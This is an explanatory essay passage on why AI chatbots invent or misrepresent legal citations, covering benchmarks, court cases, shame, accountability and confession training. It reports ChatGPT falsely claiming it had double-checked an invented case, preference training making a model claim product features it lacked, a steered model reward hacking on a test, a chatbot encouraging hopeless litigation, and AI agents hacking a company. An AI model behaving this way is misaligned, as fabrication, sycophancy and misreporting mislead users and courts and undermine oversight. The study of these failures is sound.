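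A newer test from the same firm is much stricter. For *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practicing attorneys wrote 413 research questions and listed everything a correct answer must contain, about nine items on average. An answer passed only if it contained every item and its links led to the authorities it named. Thirteen models released between February and June 2026 could search the web and CourtListener, read whole opinions and store them for later use. Each model also answered once without tools.

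| Model | Passed, without tools | Passed, with tools | Partial credit, without tools | Partial credit, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.7% | 42.9% | 63.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.8% | 40.0% | 57.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3% | 30.8% | 60.8% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.9% | 15.5% | 48.4% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.2% | 12.6% | 42.6% | 68.0% |

The weakest model with tools did better than the strongest model without them. Being able to search mattered more than how much a model searched. Kimi K2.6 used its tools an average of 112 times per question and passed 15.5 percent, while Claude Opus 4.8 used them about 29 times and passed most often. Drozdov and colleagues found that the stronger models spent their effort reading and checking authorities instead of repeating searches.

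An answer can fail this test without containing a hallucination. A model that got each of nine items right 91 percent of the time, independently, would get all nine right 43 percent of the time. Many failed answers were therefore mostly correct but left out a rule, an exception or a controlling case. In 4.3 percent of all runs, the answer contained everything required but failed because a link was invalid or did not lead to the authority named. The full rate of citation errors may be higher, because some answers that failed for other reasons may also have had bad links.

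### From invented cases to misrepresented ones

Searching a legal database prevents invented cases more easily than misrepresented ones, because a model can find a real decision and still misread it. Suppose a model without search writes 100 citations, of which 20 are invented and 10 misrepresent a real case. If search prevents 19 of the inventions and 4 of the misrepresentations, errors fall from 30 to 7. But a lawyer who checks only that each case exists would have caught 20 of the original 30 errors, but only 1 of the remaining 7.

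Misrepresented authorities already appear in about 42 percent of the matters in Charlotin's database. Demir mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which someone admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. But none of the tests above tracked both kinds of error across successive models, so it is unclear how fast the mix is changing.

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) describes a brief in which every case the court questioned was real. John Farris had received a longer sentence because the trial judge found that he had led others in dealing drugs. His lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload court documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which wrote a first draft of the appeal, and Howe then worked on it for six hours. The judges became suspicious when they saw the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results".

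The brief attributed three quotations to real authorities that did not contain them. It claimed that the court had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. It also quoted *United States v. Anthony* as finding no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone. The defendant had conceded that he had supervised someone, and the court ruled in his favor only because of how the trial judge had counted the participants. Howe admitted that AI had produced these errors and that he had not checked the draft properly.

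Access to a legal database was not enough to prevent these errors, though the opinion does not show whether CoCounsel retrieved the wrong passages, misread the right ones or wrote the quotations without consulting the decisions. All three false quotations helped Farris. This fits the idea that asking a model to argue one side influences which falsehoods it produces, but a single brief can't establish that, especially since any draft written for Farris would have emphasized cases that seemed to help him.

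## Whether the absence of shame explains invented cases

Steven Howe had to admit to a federal appeals court that his brief contained false quotations. Most people would find that humiliating, and fear of such humiliation helps keep lawyers from making up cases. If a chatbot cannot feel humiliated, that might explain why it invents cases so readily.

### The claim and its three parts

Kalai and colleagues come close to making this argument. They write that for a person, "fabricating birthdays will quickly result in embarrassment", and that people learn the value of admitting doubt in "the school of hard knocks", while models are always in "test-taking" mode. But they use embarrassment only as an illustration, and attribute fabrication to how models are scored.

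Other writers mention chatbots' lack of feelings but don't blame it for the errors. In *Why Do Chatbots Make So Many Mistakes?* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), Allen Frances, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Duke University, reminds users that a chatbot "does not have feelings to hurt" and that any embarrassment they see in it is imaginary. He means that they should check its references without worrying about being rude. He attributes the inventions to word prediction, to companies that value engagement above truth, and to chatbots' trouble admitting ignorance.

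Jennifer Gibbs, a lawyer in Dallas, compares AI to narcissists in her ABA Journal opinion column *Narcissistic Lawyers and Artificial Intelligence*. She writes that both lack empathy, and that narcissists "lie, confabulate and inflate the truth" when they have no answer. She does not mention shame, and she attributes hallucinations to the limits of the training data.

The argument from shame combines three claims that need different evidence:

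- Models feel no shame.
- Nothing in a model does the job that shame does in people, which is to make them hold back a statement that could turn out to be false.
- Models invent cases because they lack this restraint.

Whether models feel anything is unsettled. A model might feel shame that has no effect on what it writes, or it might hold back doubtful citations without feeling anything. Researchers can still test what causes models to invent cases by changing something in a model or its training and counting the invented cases.

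### Why a constant lack cannot explain varying error rates

If no model feels shame, the absence of shame cannot explain why some models invent more cases than others, or why one model does well on some laws and badly on others. In Alrajeh's test, models did far better on the European privacy law than on the Saudi one, although shame would have been absent for both.

Wei and colleagues more than halved a Llama model's wrong answers by training it under a scoring rule that favored "I don't know" over a wrong answer. A model can therefore become much more careful without shame, so the absence of shame can't be the whole explanation for invented cases.

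The absence of shame could still contribute to invented cases in every model, much as oxygen contributes to every house fire without explaining why one house burned and another did not. All models might invent fewer cases if they had something like shame, even though its absence explains none of the differences between them. If all existing models lack shame, comparing them cannot test this possibility. Researchers would have to add something that works like shame to a model and see whether it invents fewer cases.

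Even in people, shame can prevent a false statement only if they suspect that it is false. Fortune (2023) reported that LoDuca told the court in *Mata*, "It never dawned on me that this was a bogus case", and said that the outcome "pains me to no end". He evidently could feel bad about the invented cases, but this did not help while he believed they were real. The same limit would apply to a model that is confident in a wrong answer, as GPT-6 Luna usually was when it picked false holdings in Demir's trial.

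People also bluff when they do have doubts. Kalai and colleagues point out that students submit plausible exam answers they have little confidence in. Students can feel shame, but the way exams are scored can outweigh it.

### Apologies and threats

Chatbots often apologize when users catch them in an error, but these apologies are weak evidence about whether they feel shame. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* says that models may say they are sorry for a mistake because training pushes them to act like a character with human-like traits. A model could learn to apologize this way without having feelings, and one that did have feelings might not apologize.

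A model's apology is also weak evidence that it will be more careful afterward. In *Mata*, ChatGPT apologized to Schwartz and vouched for the invented case in the same reply. A person ashamed of a mistake would usually be more careful with the next statement. Researchers could test whether apologizing has any such effect on a model by counting the cases it invents before and after an apology, and comparing the results with conversations in which it corrects an error without apologizing.

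A threat in the prompt looks like a more direct test. A lawyer could tell the model that a judge will read every invented case aloud in open court. If the model then invented fewer cases, however, the reason might be that the threat told it to be careful, which a plain instruction can also do. A fair experiment would compare three prompts:

1. One asks for authorities and adds nothing else.
2. Another adds that the model should name no case unless it is sure that the case exists.
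3. The last gives the same instruction and adds the threat of public embarrassment.

Only an improvement from the second prompt to the third would suggest that embarrassment matters. Even then, the model might have learned from its training text that people write more carefully when they have a lot to lose, and it could imitate them without feeling threatened. The researchers would also have to count the real cases the model names, because a threat could just make it refuse more often.

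Such prompts might not work, since the threat of losing points barely improved models' scores in the experiment by Wu and colleagues.

### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Some direct evidence about the claim that nothing in a model functions as shame does comes from studying a model's internal activity. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. They took 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word about a character feeling that emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories, subtracted the average for all the emotions, and removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text. The result was an "emotion vector" for each word,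 a direction in the space of the model's internal states.

One of the vectors is for "guilty", and the tokens it makes most likely include "guilt", "conscience", "shame" and "blamed". The researchers also wrote prompts that suggest an emotion without naming it. In the prompt for guilt, a user forgot their mother's birthday, and she found out that they were at a party instead of calling her. The vectors generally matched the emotion each prompt was meant to suggest. They also responded to meaning, not just particular words. For example, when a user reported taking a painkiller, changing only the dose from safe to dangerous changed the vectors' activity.

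The vectors affect what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs from a list of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. They then strengthened one emotion vector at a time while the model read the descriptions of half the activities. Strengthening "blissful" raised these activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and strengthening "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model otherwise chose an activity half the time, it would choose it about 77 percent of the time with "blissful" strengthened and 15 percent with "hostile" strengthened.

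The study also found effects on sycophancy, blackmail and reward hacking, which is cheating to get a high score on a task. According to the Luo Lab at Stanford University, the model began to cheat on a test when the researchers increased the activity for desperation. Something that works like an emotion can therefore make a model less honest. Shame may do the same, since people who are ashamed of a mistake sometimes hide it.

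These results weaken Gibbs's claim that AI cannot express emotions and "certainly can't understand them". Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a representation of guilt that is closely linked to the word "shame". Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their findings do not imply that the model has any subjective experience.

The existence of a "guilty" vector also doesn't mean that it restrains the model. Shame keeps people from making false statements mostly because, before they speak, they imagine being caught. The vector comes from stories about characters who feel guilty, many of whom have presumably already done something wrong, so it might make a model more apologetic after an error without making it more careful beforehand. The vectors also don't indicate whose emotion they represent. If the "guilty" vector became active in a conversation about an invented case, it might reflect the lawyer's guilt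 rather than the chatbot's.

Researchers could settle some of this by asking a model for citations from memory, strengthening the "guilty" vector just before it writes each case name, and counting the invented cases, correct citations and refusals. They would have to repeat this with a random vector of the same strength. If the guilty vector reduced inventions more than the random one did, without a similar loss of correct citations, the model would have something that can substitute for shame. If the guilty vector only added apologies, the model would not have such a substitute. Sofroniew and colleagues measured preferences and several kinds of misbehavior, but not invented citations, which might respond differently.

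### Indifference to truth

A related view attributes invented cases to a lack of concern for truth, which is easier to define than shame. It starts from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*. A liar has to keep the truth in mind in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which the bullshitter conceals "his enterprise", or what he is really up to. Bullshit can therefore be true, as when a student who hasn't done the reading says something correct about the book by luck while pretending to have read it.

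The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this to chatbots in 2024. They argued that "bullshit" is a better word than "hallucination" because models are "in an important way indifferent to the truth of their outputs". They distinguished soft bullshit, which requires only this indifference, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. ChatGPT's claim that it had double-checked *Varghese* has the form of hard bullshit because it misdescribed what ChatGPT had done, but it was hard bullshit only if a chatbot can have intentions.

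*Please Do Your Best Not to Appear in the "AI Hallucination Database"* (2025), a post on the legal blog Lowering the Bar, discusses this account and says that a lawyer cannot be indifferent to truth "and stay licensed". It adds that lawyers also got into trouble before chatbots by copying from old documents without checking the citations. But a person had written those documents and, hopefully, cared whether they were correct.

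Indifference to truth need not involve a missing feeling such as shame. *The Polite Liar* (2025) treats bullshit as a way of producing statements. On this account, any process that rewards statements for being convincing, whether or not they are accurate, produces "bullshit without bullshitter". The fault then lies in the reward, and the remedy is to change what is rewarded.

This describes pretraining well, but for famous cases, predicting the text well also means being correct. Indifference to truth is therefore mostly a problem with obscure law, as the guessing explanation also predicts.

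The main objection to the bullshit account is that models carry information about what they know, such as the signals for unfamiliar names that Ferrando and colleagues found. A model may be indifferent to truth in something like Frankfurt's sense if it invents a case despite such a signal, but it is making an honest mistake if its signals wrongly mark the case as familiar.

### Measuring indifference

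Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to separate these two kinds of error. They reject the view of Bergstrom and Ogbunu, who define chatbots' bullshit by what the designers intend because AI has no real beliefs. For Liang and colleagues, it is enough that a model represents reality in some way and favors some outcomes over others. To estimate its belief in a statement, they ask it a multiple-choice question and record the probability, *p*, that it gives to the answer "true". They then look at whether it claims in practice that the statement is true (*y* = 1) or false (*y* = 0). Their Bullshit Index is

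BI = 1 − |*r*|

where *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y*. An index near 0 means that the model's claims depend closely on its beliefs, and an index near 1 means that they have almost nothing to do with each other.

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The table shows the index for four ways of turning these probabilities into claims.

| What the model does | Statements it claims are true | *r* | BI |
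|---|---|---|---|
| Reports what it believes | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Lies every time | 0.2 and 0.1 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Pays no attention to its beliefs | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Claims anything above 0.15 | 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

A consistent liar gets a low score, as Frankfurt's distinction requires. The last row shows a weakness of the index. That model is not indifferent to its beliefs, because it claims the statements to which it assigns the highest probability and rejects the one to which it assigns the lowest. But its threshold for making a claim is very low, and its index is still much higher than the first model's.

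Liang and colleagues used the index to study preference training in a simulated online shop. A user wanted a product with a certain feature, such as 5G support, but could see only the prices. In some cases the assistant had information that the cheapest product had the feature, in others that it lacked the feature, and in the rest it had no information about the feature. They compared two small Llama models before and after training that rewarded them for satisfying users. The table gives the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

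| The assistant's information | Claimed the feature, before | Claimed the feature, after | Called it unknown, before | Called it unknown, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

The middle row is the most relevant to invented cases. Before the training, the model usually stated that it had no information. Afterwards it seldom did, and it claimed four times as often that the product had the feature. Users gave the top rating to more than 80 percent of the trained model's responses.

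The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth rather than confused about it. The index alone can't establish this, because it could rise by as much if the model merely needed less confidence to make a claim. The last row of the table is better evidence. Even when the assistant had information that the product lacked the feature, it claimed two-thirds of the time that the product had it.

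If the absence of shame caused these false claims, they should have been about as common before the training as after it, because the training changed the reward and there is no reason to think it removed a sense of shame. Not all preference training has this result. It made abstention more common in the Tülu 3 models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested. The outcome seems to depend on what the raters reward and what they can check.

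The training also had a much smaller effect outside the shop, increasing unverified claims by about 9 percent across a broader set of 2,400 situations involving 100 kinds of AI assistant, compared with 56 percent in the shop. None of these tests covered case law, but one result may be relevant to briefs. When the researchers told assistants to serve both the user and an institution with interests of its own, unverified claims rose by about 26 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 27 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The exact figures are uncertain because another language model did the grading, and people who judged the same kinds of text often disagreed.

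To apply the index to *Varghese*, a researcher would measure the model's belief by asking whether the case is real. Schwartz asked ChatGPT that question, and it answered yes. If it also gave that answer a high probability, the index would classify the invented case as an honest mistake, although ChatGPT had no information about any such decision. The method works better in the shop, where the researchers controlled what information the assistant had.

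### What embarrassment teaches people

The strongest version of the argument from shame is about learning. When someone guesses a friend's birthday wrong, the friend corrects them at once, which is more unpleasant than saying "I don't know" would have been. After enough of these moments, most people learn to admit ignorance about birthdays. Pretraining has no equivalent, because although the text may describe people who embarrassed themselves, the model faces no consequence for its own inventions.

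This version fits the evidence much better, but it no longer depends on feelings. Suppose that being wrong is three times as unpleasant for someone as being right is pleasant, and that admitting ignorance is neutral. That person should answer only when more than 75 percent sure, the same threshold that a three-point penalty sets for a model. The calculation uses only the size of the penalty, not how it feels, so a developer can impose the same penalty with a number in a scoring rule.

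Shame teaches people to admit ignorance only if being wrong embarrasses them more than not knowing. A junior lawyer may be as ashamed to tell a partner that no case exists as to cite a wrong one. Shame then works like the binary rule in Wei and colleagues' experiment, which did nothing to discourage guessing.

Models do receive a kind of social feedback, because preference training depends on people's approval, but the people giving it often haven't checked the answer. Users in the simulated shop could not see whether a product had the feature, and they gave high ratings to assistants that falsely said it did. A rater who never looks up a citation can likewise reward an invented case. The friend in the birthday example gives much better feedback because the friend knows the right answer.

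The feedback also has to be used in training. Schwartz could have told ChatGPT how much trouble its cases had caused him, and it would probably have apologized. But a conversation does not change the numbers in the network, so the next lawyer would have been using the same model. The complaint could make later models more careful only if OpenAI trained them on it or on others like it.

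## Whether the absence of accountability explains invented cases

On May 30, 2023, five days after Schwartz admitted that his cases came from ChatGPT, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, issued a standing order. It required all lawyers and people representing themselves in his court to file a certificate stating either that no generative AI would draft any part of their filings or that a person would check whatever it drafted. According to Fortune's *Prone to hallucinations and bias* (2023), Starr thought chatbots were useful for form divorces and for flagging possible errors in documents, but unfit for legal briefing because they make things up and may be biased.

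On bias, Starr pointed out that lawyers swear an oath to set aside their prejudices and uphold the law, while the people who program chatbots do not have to. He concluded that the programs hold no allegiance to a client, the law or the truth, and called them "unbound by any sense of duty, honor, or justice" in the order, which eDiscovery Today's *Mandatory Certification Regarding Generative AI Required by Texas Judge* (2023) quotes at length.

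Yet the order did not treat the missing oath as decisive. Anyone who believed a chatbot was accurate and reliable enough for briefing could ask permission to use it and explain why. The signer of a filing remained responsible for its contents under Rule 11, the federal rule on what a signature certifies, even if AI had drafted them.

A court can't fine or disbar a chatbot. It can penalize only the person who files a false citation or the company that developed the model. If the absence of accountability explains invented cases, penalizing either one should reduce the number of invented cases.

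### Why fines have not stopped false citations

Lawyers already had a lot to lose in 2023, and the penalties in *Mata* became widely known, yet false citations still reached the courts in 2026. In *Farris* and in the October case that Demir mentions, people admitted they had relied on an AI tool without checking its work properly. The lawyers in *Mata* likewise said they had filed the cases without suspecting that any were invented.

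People who face punishment have reason to plead ignorance, and Schwartz's account changed as the case went on. But if these explanations are even roughly true, the threat of a fine failed because the lawyers did not think they were at risk. A lawyer who weighs the costs will check the citations only if

*q* × *d* × *C* > *h*

where *q* is the chance, in the lawyer's own estimation, that the filing contains a false citation, *d* is the chance that the court will notice it, *C* is the cost of being caught, and *h* is the cost of checking.

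Suppose that checking 20 citations takes $600 worth of time, that courts notice half of all false citations, and that being caught costs $20,000 in fines, lost work and embarrassment. At the error rate of the best GPT-4o model in Liu and colleagues' test, 20 citations have a 22 percent chance of including a false one. The expected loss is 0.22 × 0.5 × $20,000, or $2,200, so checking is worthwhile. A lawyer who puts the chance at 1 percent expects to lose only $100 and skips the check. The cost of being caught would have to exceed $120,000 before checking seemed worthwhile to that lawyer, and a lawyer who puts the chance at zero would skip the check however large the fine.

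Chatbots do little to correct such overconfidence, since they often state high confidence in false citations, as they did in Alrajeh's test.

Knowing that chatbots invent things may do more than the threat of a fine to make users catch false claims. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a journalist named Riehl who asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit. The summary falsely accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a foundation. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before and had read OpenAI's warnings, and within 90 minutes he knew that the accusation was false. He also had advantages that Schwartz lacked, since he sat on the foundation's board and knew that the lawsuit was too recent for that version of ChatGPT to have learned about it.

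Fines are less of a deterrent to people who represent themselves, since they have no license or legal career to lose. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, cites two studies that flagged AI writing in more than 18 percent of filings by self-represented people, a share that has grown every year since ChatGPT's release. AI-detection software makes mistakes, so the figure is approximate.

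This evidence concerns whether people check citations, not what the model writes. If a lawyer who faces disbarment and a student who faces no penalty type the same words, a chatbot gives them the same answer. We therefore can't infer much from the failure of fines about how models would behave if their developers had to pay.

### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

Developers can change their models, so holding them liable might reduce how often the models invent cases. The insurer Nippon Life (2026) sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on March 4, in one of the first lawsuits to seek damages from a developer over a chatbot's legal work. No court has yet tested its allegations.

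Graciela Dela Torre sued Nippon Life for ending her disability benefits. In January 2024 she settled and gave up all further claims. A year later she told her lawyer that the settlement rested on errors and omissions and that she wanted to reopen the case. He replied that she could not because she had signed a release. According to the complaint, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT answered that he was. She fired her lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to undo the settlement.

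ChatGPT allegedly drafted Dela Torre's motion to reopen the case, in which she argued, among other things, that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. The judge denied it in February 2025, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". Nippon Life counts another 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in that case. Dela Torre then added Nippon Life to a second lawsuit, in which the insurer counts 44 motions and similar papers and 14 requests that the court accept a fact without proof. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT drafted or helped to draft all of them.

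One of these papers cited *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.*, 944 F. Supp. 2d 602 (D.S.C. 2013), as a decision that refused to enforce an arbitration clause. Nippon Life found no case with that name and reference. Page 602 is part of a decision about overtime pay, and page 609, the exact page Dela Torre cited, is part of one about job discrimination. The complaint includes a screenshot of ChatGPT answering yes when asked only whether it is familiar with *Carr v. Gateway*. The answer gives the same reference and year, which suggests that the citation came from ChatGPT. Lawyers make citation errors too. For example, the complaint dates the overtime decision to 2018, although that volume contains decisions from 2013.

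Nippon Life makes three claims:

- **Interference with a contract.** OpenAI knew about the settlement from what Dela Torre typed, and intentionally induced her to break it.
- **Abuse of process.** OpenAI, through ChatGPT, helped her use court procedures to harass the insurer.
- **Unlicensed practice of law.** ChatGPT gave legal advice and drafted court papers. The complaint notes that it has passed the bar exam, but that no state has admitted it to practice.

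Nippon Life, the insurer, wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order that bars OpenAI from practicing law in Illinois. The false citation is a small part of its case. The insurer would have had to answer dozens of motions even if every citation in them had been correct. If it wins, OpenAI will pay mainly because ChatGPT encouraged and helped a user to pursue a hopeless case, which is closer to sycophancy than to inventing citations.

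OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the suit. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes the company's argument that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill. OpenAI added that users agree not to rely on ChatGPT in place of professional advice, and that Dela Torre's arguments were her own responsibility. According to Kalish, it also argued that a program that predicts words cannot have the knowledge and intent the claims require.

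Nippon Life replied that the defendant is OpenAI, which showed its intent in how it trained the model and monitors users' chats. It also pointed to OpenAI's report on an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked another company. In that report, OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal and wrote about what they knew.

Kalish thinks OpenAI is inconsistent in praising ChatGPT's help to people without lawyers while calling it a mere word predictor. Both positions can be true, since a calculator is useful without intending anything. The practical weakness of OpenAI's defense is that it leaves the user to answer for legal text she may be unable to check. The case was still pending in October 2026.

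Even a victory for Nippon Life might not reduce invented cases. Stanford Law School points out that OpenAI could obey an order to stop practicing law only by redesigning its system, and that a court would have to specify which outputs to refuse and how to measure compliance. It proposes that a chatbot slow down before writing a document meant for filing, by asking for missing facts, separating the user's claims from what the record shows, and raising counterarguments. If the user mentions a final judgment against her or a lawyer she already has, the chatbot would stop and refer her to a licensed lawyer. These steps could well have helped Dela Torre, but none requires the chatbot to look up a citation.

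### What courts have decided about developers

Courts have ruled on whether developers are responsible for other kinds of false output, mostly in suits by people or companies whose reputations a chatbot had damaged. They have so far reached different conclusions.

Walters sued OpenAI over the embezzlement accusation and lost in a Georgia court in May 2025. The court held that a reader like Riehl, who knew that ChatGPT invents things, would not have taken the output as fact. It also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless. Walters argued that releasing a chatbot known to hallucinate was negligent in itself, but the court said this rule would make developers liable for every error "no matter the care" they took. Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual damages, so the case was a poor test. Eric Goldman's blog adds that judging OpenAI by industry practices favors it as the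 market leader, because a company of its size largely sets those practices.

A court in Munich was much stricter with Google, whose AI-generated search summaries, called AI Overviews, had linked two publishers to subscription traps and fraud. Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). The judges replied that a summary which evaluates information and restates it in its own words is Google's own statement. They ordered Google to stop spreading the claims and to pay 80 percent of the legal costs. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) dates the decision to May 28, 2026 and describes it as an interim injunction. Google said it would appeal.

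In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a suit against Google over false accusations by Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, but did not decide whether Google was liable. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Starbuck also says that Google deliberately biased the model against him, a claim he bases on what the chatbot told him. The judge declined to rule this theory out before the parties had exchanged evidence. But a chatbot's account of its own programming deserves little trust, given that ChatGPT gave assurances that *Varghese* was a real case.

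An invented case usually damages nobody's reputation, except perhaps that of a judge named as its author. It harms the client, the opposing party and the court, and none of these rulings settles whether a developer owes them anything. The Georgia court's reasoning would make a claim difficult, because every major chatbot warns users about errors.

It is also unclear how much difference liability would make. Developers already have commercial reasons to reduce hallucinations, and the Georgia court accepted expert testimony that OpenAI had gone to great lengths to do so. A lack of liability also cannot explain why one company's models differ. American law on chatbots' errors changed little between mid-2024 and late 2025, yet in Liu and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave false citations far more often than its best GPT-4o model.

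Liability could make answers worse in other ways. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement on the accuracy of AI systems. According to Stanford Law School, the agency worries that some state liability rules push developers to alter accurate answers to avoid being sued. In legal research, developers who feared lawsuits would most likely make their chatbots refuse to discuss a user's case at all.

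### Answering to an audience

Accountability can reduce people's biases, have no effect on them or make them worse, according to a research review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999), *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. It helps most when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose view they don't know, and who is well informed and cares about accuracy. If they know the audience's view, they tend to shift toward it.

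Philip Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability nearly always affects decisions but is "not always good". He described it as a matter of who must answer to whom, for what and under which rules. *Do the Right Thing* found a similar effect when staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress whatever the people they answered to would find acceptable, rather than the most accurate information.

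Lawyers have both kinds of audience. Schwartz answered to a judge who cared about accuracy and whose view of the bankruptcy argument he did not know, and to a client who needed that argument to succeed.

A chatbot in preference training is also accountable to someone, in the sense that the rater's choice changes what it will write in future. The conversation often reveals which answer the user wants, and the rater may not look anything up. People conform under similar conditions. The table compares the rater with three other possible audiences for a chatbot's legal answer.

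| Audience | Is its preferred answer easy to infer? | Does it check the citation? | Does its verdict change the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater in preference training | Often | Often not | Yes |
| Training program with an answer key | No | Yes | Yes |
| User in a conversation | Often | Sometimes | Only if the developer trains on it |
| Judge reading a brief | Rarely | Often | No |

Sycophancy and missing accountability are conflicting explanations, because under the first, false statements come from pressure to please an audience, and under the second, they come from a lack of pressure. If a developer trains a model harder on raters' approval, the sycophancy explanation predicts more false statements and the accountability explanation predicts fewer.

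Liang and colleagues' simulated shop comes close to testing this. Training a model to satisfy users who couldn't check its claims made it invent product features more often, whereas penalizing wrong answers in Wei and colleagues' experiments made errors rarer. Both models were held accountable for what they wrote, but only the second was judged against the truth. A general lack of accountability therefore explains invented cases poorly. A lack of accountability for accuracy explains them better, though this is hard to separate from the argument that models guess because training rewards it.

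Similar results in people and models need not have the same cause. A person can foresee having to explain a decision and prepare for it, while training makes rewarded answers more likely.

### Training models to confess

Developers can also add a second report that is judged by a different standard. Suppose a model invents a case and the grader, who doesn't notice, gives the answer a high score. If admitting the invention lowered that score, training would teach the model not to admit it.

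Researchers at OpenAI tried to remove this conflict in 2025 by having a model write its answer and then a separate confession of any misbehavior in it. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, regardless of how well the model had done the task. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which summarizes their work, reports that misbehavior seldom went unconfessed.

A confession does not change the answer's score, so it leaves the reward for inventing a case in place and can only warn the reader afterward. *Split Personality Training* also objects that training for honest confessions adjusts the same parameters that produce the ordinary answers, and could in theory make those answers worse. Its method puts honest reporting in a small add-on network that is switched off while the main model answers.

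The low rate of false negatives also concerns misbehavior, and is weak evidence about mistakes that a model has not noticed. A model that ignores an instruction or cheats on a task can usually find the evidence by rereading the conversation, but detecting an invented citation requires checking it against a law library. Suppose a model invents 20 citations, has some internal sign of doubt about 8 of them, and confesses to all 8. The confession is honest, but the lawyer gets no warning about the other 12. GPT-6 Luna was highly confident in the false holdings it picked in Demir's trial, which suggests that the unnoticed share could be large.

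Training models to admit factual errors might help a little. *Split Personality Training* describes another group's experiment, in which models trained to admit mistakes on simple factual questions also became more willing to admit to hidden goals. This shows that a habit of admitting things can spread, but a model still has to detect an error before it can admit it.

A confession would help a lawyer more if it covered how the model arrived at each citation. Even if a model can't determine whether a case is real, it can report whether it ran a search and opened the decision, and the developer can check that report against the system's records. In *Mata*, an honest report would have stated that ChatGPT had consulted no database, which would have given Schwartz a reason to look up every case before LoDuca signed.
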